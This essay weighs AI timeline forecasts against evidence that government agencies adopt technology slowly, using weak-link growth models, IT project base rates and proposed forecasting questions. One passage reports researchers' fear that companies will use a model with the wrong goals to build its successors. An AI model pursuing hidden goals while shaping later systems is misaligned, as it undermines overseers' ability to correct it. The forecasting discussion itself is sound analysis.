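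In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the automation of coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecast that moved this much within a year could move again, in either direction. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. They argue that AI has improved much faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Whether they are right matters a great deal for the 2027 date, but the history of government IT can't settle that question.

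| Position | Forecast | What it assumes about organisations |
|---|---|---|
| *AI as Normal Technology* | Transformative effects take decades | Organisations must rearrange their work to get most of the benefit, and do so at human speed |
| *The missing quadrant* | Organisational change sets the pace | The same, but reform can shorten the delays |
| *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | An AI company can use its own models quickly, and nobody imposes a substantial slowdown |

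The assumption that nobody slows development depends partly on what governments do. A government that takes years to change its procedures is less likely to organise a slowdown within months, so evidence that bureaucracies are slow slightly strengthens the case for 2027. The dangers that most worry Lifland and colleagues don't require agencies to adopt AI. They fear that companies will use a model with the wrong goals to build its successors, or that China will steal the method for training it.

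A forecast that society will also change within a year or two depends on the further assumption that very capable AI removes the delays inside other organisations. The project records are directly relevant to that assumption.

### A project that starts in December 2026

A public IT project that began now and took the average 3.9 years would end around November 2030. It would be just over a quarter complete at the end of 2027, when AI outperforms human researchers in the fastest forecasts.

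This isn't evidence against the 2027 date, because AI companies aren't waiting for the project. The agency could still get advanced AI before 2030, since its staff could use new models as they appear, as Pentagon staff did within months of getting access.

The project might also finish sooner, since most of the work would happen after the new AI arrived. If the AI arrived at the end of 2027 and halved the time needed for the remaining work, the project would end in mid-2029. The AI would have to cut that time by nearly two-thirds for the project to finish by the end of 2028.

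Faster coding alone could not do that, because construction is only part of a project. But AI that could do all white-collar work could also write the requirements, compare the bids, plan the tests and train the staff. The remaining steps would be those that the law reserves for particular people. An AI model could draft a new benefits rule in a minute, but legislators would still have to vote for it, and claimants would still need time to send evidence and appeal. Governments can shorten those steps too, as Britain did for its furlough scheme, but somebody has to decide to.

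If the fast forecasts are right, governments will face the first years of very capable AI mostly with the systems they already run, plus whatever they can set up in a few months. A new system approved in response to a crisis in 2028 would probably not be ready until after the crisis.

### Weak-link models of growth

Economists' weak-link models describe how slow organisations could hold back an economy full of capable AI. In these models, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones limit total output. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), observes that a desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

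Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, illustrate the idea with a formula for total output *Y* from tasks *Y*ᵢ:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1 and every task but one has infinite output, total output equals the output of that one task.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to American data and simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks that people do. The paper is a preliminary draft, and part of its evidence comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic".

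A simplified version gives a sense of how large the public and regulated share must be to matter. Suppose σ is 0.5 and slow sectors start with a share *s* of the economy. Then

growth of the whole = 1 / (*s* / growth of slow sectors + (1 − *s*) / growth of fast sectors)

where growth means output at the end divided by output at the start. The formula has the same shape as the one for a project in which AI speeds up only the construction. Suppose fast sectors grow by 30% a year for ten years and slow sectors by 2%.

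| Slow sectors' share at the start | Average annual growth over ten years | Slow sectors' share of spending at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% | 25% | 37% |
| 20% | 16% | 74% |
| 40% | 10% | 88% |

If 5% of the economy is slow, growth over a decade hardly changes, but if 20% is slow, the growth rate almost halves. Government purchases are roughly a sixth of American GDP, and health care is about as large, with some overlap. Not all of that is slow, but some private industries are slow too. Even if 40% of the economy barely grew and overall growth were only 10%, that would still be far outside modern American experience. Slow bureaucracies are therefore a stronger reason to doubt 30% growth than to doubt that AI will transform the economy.

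The result depends heavily on σ. If 20% of the economy does not grow at all and the rest grows without limit, total output can rise at most 1.7-fold when σ is 0.25, fivefold when σ is 0.5, and 625-fold when σ is 0.8. A sector's share of spending can also understate its importance. A building permit costs little, but if a factory cannot open without one, the permit office can hold up the whole investment.

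Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of their disagreement to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects earlier automation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite side and identifies human verification as the last weak link. If AI does 99% of the work but people must check it, the checking limits total output. Benefits offices would reach this limit early if the law still required an employee to decide every claim.

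Laboratories have weak links too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that an economy could produce with unlimited computing power when AI can do a share α of research tasks:

maximum research = *L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here *L* is the amount of human research labour. With σ at 0.5, automating half the tasks allows at most four times the research that people could do alone, and automating 90% allows at most 100 times. The limit rises this steeply because researchers move to the tasks that AI cannot do. Workers could likewise move from automated industries into hospitals and public offices, so the 2% growth assumed for slow sectors may be too low.

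### Whether others can route around slow organisations

Private firms, new entrants and rival states might do what slow organisations fail to do. Each of these alternatives raises σ in the growth model.

Alternatives to bureaucracies work best where the law does not reserve the work for them. People already ask chatbots to explain tax and welfare rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments lag far behind in offering this service. New firms also have no old processes to protect, an advantage that helped electricity spread through manufacturing. But a new firm can't award a disability pension or approve its own medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that contracting such functions out may make them less accountable to the public.

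Rival states don't have to wait for another country's agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, with large effects on their power. A state that accepted weaker safeguards might integrate AI sooner, and a slow permit office elsewhere would then delay only its own country. But rival states have their own bureaucracies, so this argument needs evidence that some large state is faster. The project databases in this field cover mainly rich democracies, so they can't provide it.

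### The danger of slow adoption and the danger of haste

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that slow government adoption is itself a danger. AI may cause problems faster than a government of ordinary competence can handle them. Companies that use AI well could gain money and influence that agencies cannot match or oversee. An agency that delays may have to adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, with less time for testing and less bargaining power over suppliers.

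Vaintrob expects the gap between government and companies to widen because companies gain more capability during a fixed delay as progress accelerates. Suppose companies start with 1 unit of capability and double it every year, and government is always two years behind. After two years, companies have 4 units and government has 1. After four years, companies have 16 and government has 4, so the gap has grown from 3 units to 12.

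Vaintrob's April 2025 essay gives evidence that government was falling behind, but that evidence is now dated because agencies have since given general-purpose models to large numbers of staff. The essay's argument is stronger on integrating AI into agencies' work, where most agencies have changed little, and on the expertise needed to oversee AI.

Slow adoption also does not protect against misuse. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone can use AI to attack the financial system without going through the procurement process that the agency defending it must follow.

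The opposing case rests on the harm that hasty systems have done. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how far the harm can spread when an agency automates a task before fixing the legal fault in it. If an agency hastily deployed a harmful system in January 2028 and the median detection lag of 38 months held, the authorities would acknowledge the harm around March 2031. Vaintrob accepts much of this and lists unsafe deployment, subversion by whoever controls the systems, and a race between states among the risks. A reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *The AI Adoption Gap* still asked for a fuller discussion of the downsides, including government dependence on AI.

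Much of the conflict goes away if agencies adopt AI at different speeds for different work. A government's response to AI depends mainly on a few offices that test models, defend networks and advise ministers. Mistakes in these offices usually reach a colleague first, who can check them, while mistakes in a benefits office reach a claimant, who may be unable to. The case for speed is therefore strongest in the first kind of office, and Robodebt is mostly a warning about the second. Vaintrob also suggests preparing teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency, which would reduce the danger of a late rush without requiring every agency to hurry now.

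### Forecasts that put numbers on diffusion

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. The panel's figures for earlier years were 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027, according to the prediction-market question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* Traders on that question gave a 52% chance that the 2027 share would be below 10%, but few people had traded.

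Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, matches AI use in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours with a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves about a quarter of each assisted hour. At that rate, an increase in AI use from 4% to 18% of work hours over five years would raise productivity by roughly 3.5 percentage points, or about 0.7 a year. That would be a large gain by recent standards, but far from explosive growth. This estimate could be much too low if agents completed whole jobs, because AI could then save far more than a quarter of each assisted hour.

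Economists expect similarly modest effects. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports on a survey in which the median economist forecast annual growth of 3.5% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. The economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, yet their overall growth forecasts barely exceeded recent trends. In their written explanations, they cited slow diffusion. The survey measures economists' beliefs about organisations, and many economists probably base theirs on the same history of electricity and computers.

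Forecasters' track records give reasons to distrust both sides. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also predicted slower progress than occurred, and company leaders slightly faster. But those predictions were mostly about what AI could do. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a well-known 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and judged that its technical forecasts had held up but its political and cultural ones mostly had not. A good record on capabilities is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting what agencies will do.

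### Four questions to score by 2028

Short-term forecasting questions about agencies would provide better evidence. The starting forecasts below use the base rates from government records, except the VA forecast, which is a judgement.

| Question | Starting forecast | Answer that would suggest the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the pilots in the 2026 federal inventory will agencies have deployed in the 2027 one? | 20% to 40% | Above 50% |
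| By the end of 2027, will VA let AI decide some disability claims without an employee deciding each one? | 5% to 10% chance | Yes |
| How many of the seven unfinished replacements from GAO's 2019 list will agencies complete by the end of 2027? | About one | Three or more |
| By the end of 2027, will a court, auditor or inspector general find that an agency's generative AI wrongly harmed at least 1,000 people? | About a 6% chance | Yes |

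The question about pilots measures organisational adoption. It can be answered only if agencies keep the same project identifiers from one inventory to the next, which OMB could require now. The VA question measures integration, because in July 2026 an employee still decided every claim.

GAO's list can be used to test whether AI is speeding up the replacement of old systems. If the old rate of about 6% a year continued, there would be only a 9% chance of three or more completions by the end of 2027. The test would require GAO to check the systems again, as it did in 2025.

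The 6% for harm starts from a 46% chance that some agency's generative AI is already causing undetected harm on that scale. That 46% is a starting estimate of 50%, lowered because no such case has come to light so far. Based on the detection lags of the six earlier scandals, the harm, if it exists, has about a 14% chance of coming to light by the end of 2027. If no case emerges by then, the 46% would therefore fall only to about 42%. Finding a case would be much more informative, since it would mean either that harm is common or that authorities now find it faster.

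These questions alone will not settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor or the AI Futures Project are right, because AI that arrived in late 2027 would have had no time to change an agency. Forecasters also need conditional questions, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends too. They could estimate the chance that VA lets AI decide claims by the end of 2029 if AI able to do all white-collar work exists by the end of 2027, and the chance if it does not. Someone who thinks organisations set the pace of adoption might answer 20% and 15%, while someone who thinks capable AI removes organisational delay might answer 80% and 15%. If such AI does exist by the end of 2027, VA's claims process in 2029 will be a direct test of the two forecasts.
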